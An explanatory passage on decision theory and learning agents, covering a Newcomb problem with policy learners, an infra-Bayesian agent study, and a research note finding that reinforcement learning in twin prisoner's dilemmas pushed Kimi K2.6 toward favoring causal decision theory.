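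Suppose the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor knows the learner's policy exactly, but can't foresee what the learner will do in a particular round. If the learner one-boxes 90 percent of the time, the predictor fills the opaque box in 90 percent of rounds. One-boxing then earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $10, so the learner starts to two-box more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, but two-boxing still earns $1 more than one-boxing, so the learner keeps shifting until it always two-boxes and earns $1 a round. It would have earned $10 a round if it had always one-boxed.

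Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies instead. It is "infra-Bayesian", meaning that when it can't assign probabilities to some possibilities, it judges each policy by the worst of them. With the same prizes, it one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. This test shows little about the infra-Bayesian approach, although Aryal and colleagues present it as a success. EDT has the same threshold, and they had told the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against.

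The worst-case rule would make a difference if the agent knew only that the accuracy was between 0.5 and 0.9. Always one-boxing might earn as little as $5 a round, and always two-boxing as little as $2. One-boxing half the time would earn $5.50 on average whatever the accuracy, so the agent would in effect toss a coin.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, tests whether training a language model on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself also changes its opinions. The researchers used Kimi K2.6. Mutual cooperation earned each copy 1 point, and mutual defection earned 0. If only one copy defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1. Kimi answered each prompt sixteen times. The researchers scored each answer against the other fifteen and reinforced those that scored above average.

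If twelve of the sixteen answers cooperate, they score an average of 0.47 points each, while the four that defect score 1.6 each. The training therefore makes defection more likely, even though every answer would score 1 point if all sixteen cooperated and 0 if all sixteen defected.

The effect spread to abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. Kimi's answers never called it irrational to cooperate with a copy of itself before training, but 18 out of 20 did afterwards.

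The researchers designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on problems like these. More ordinary training with several AIs might have a similar but probably weaker effect, which other training might override. Training hasn't yet turned the leading models into followers of CDT. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.
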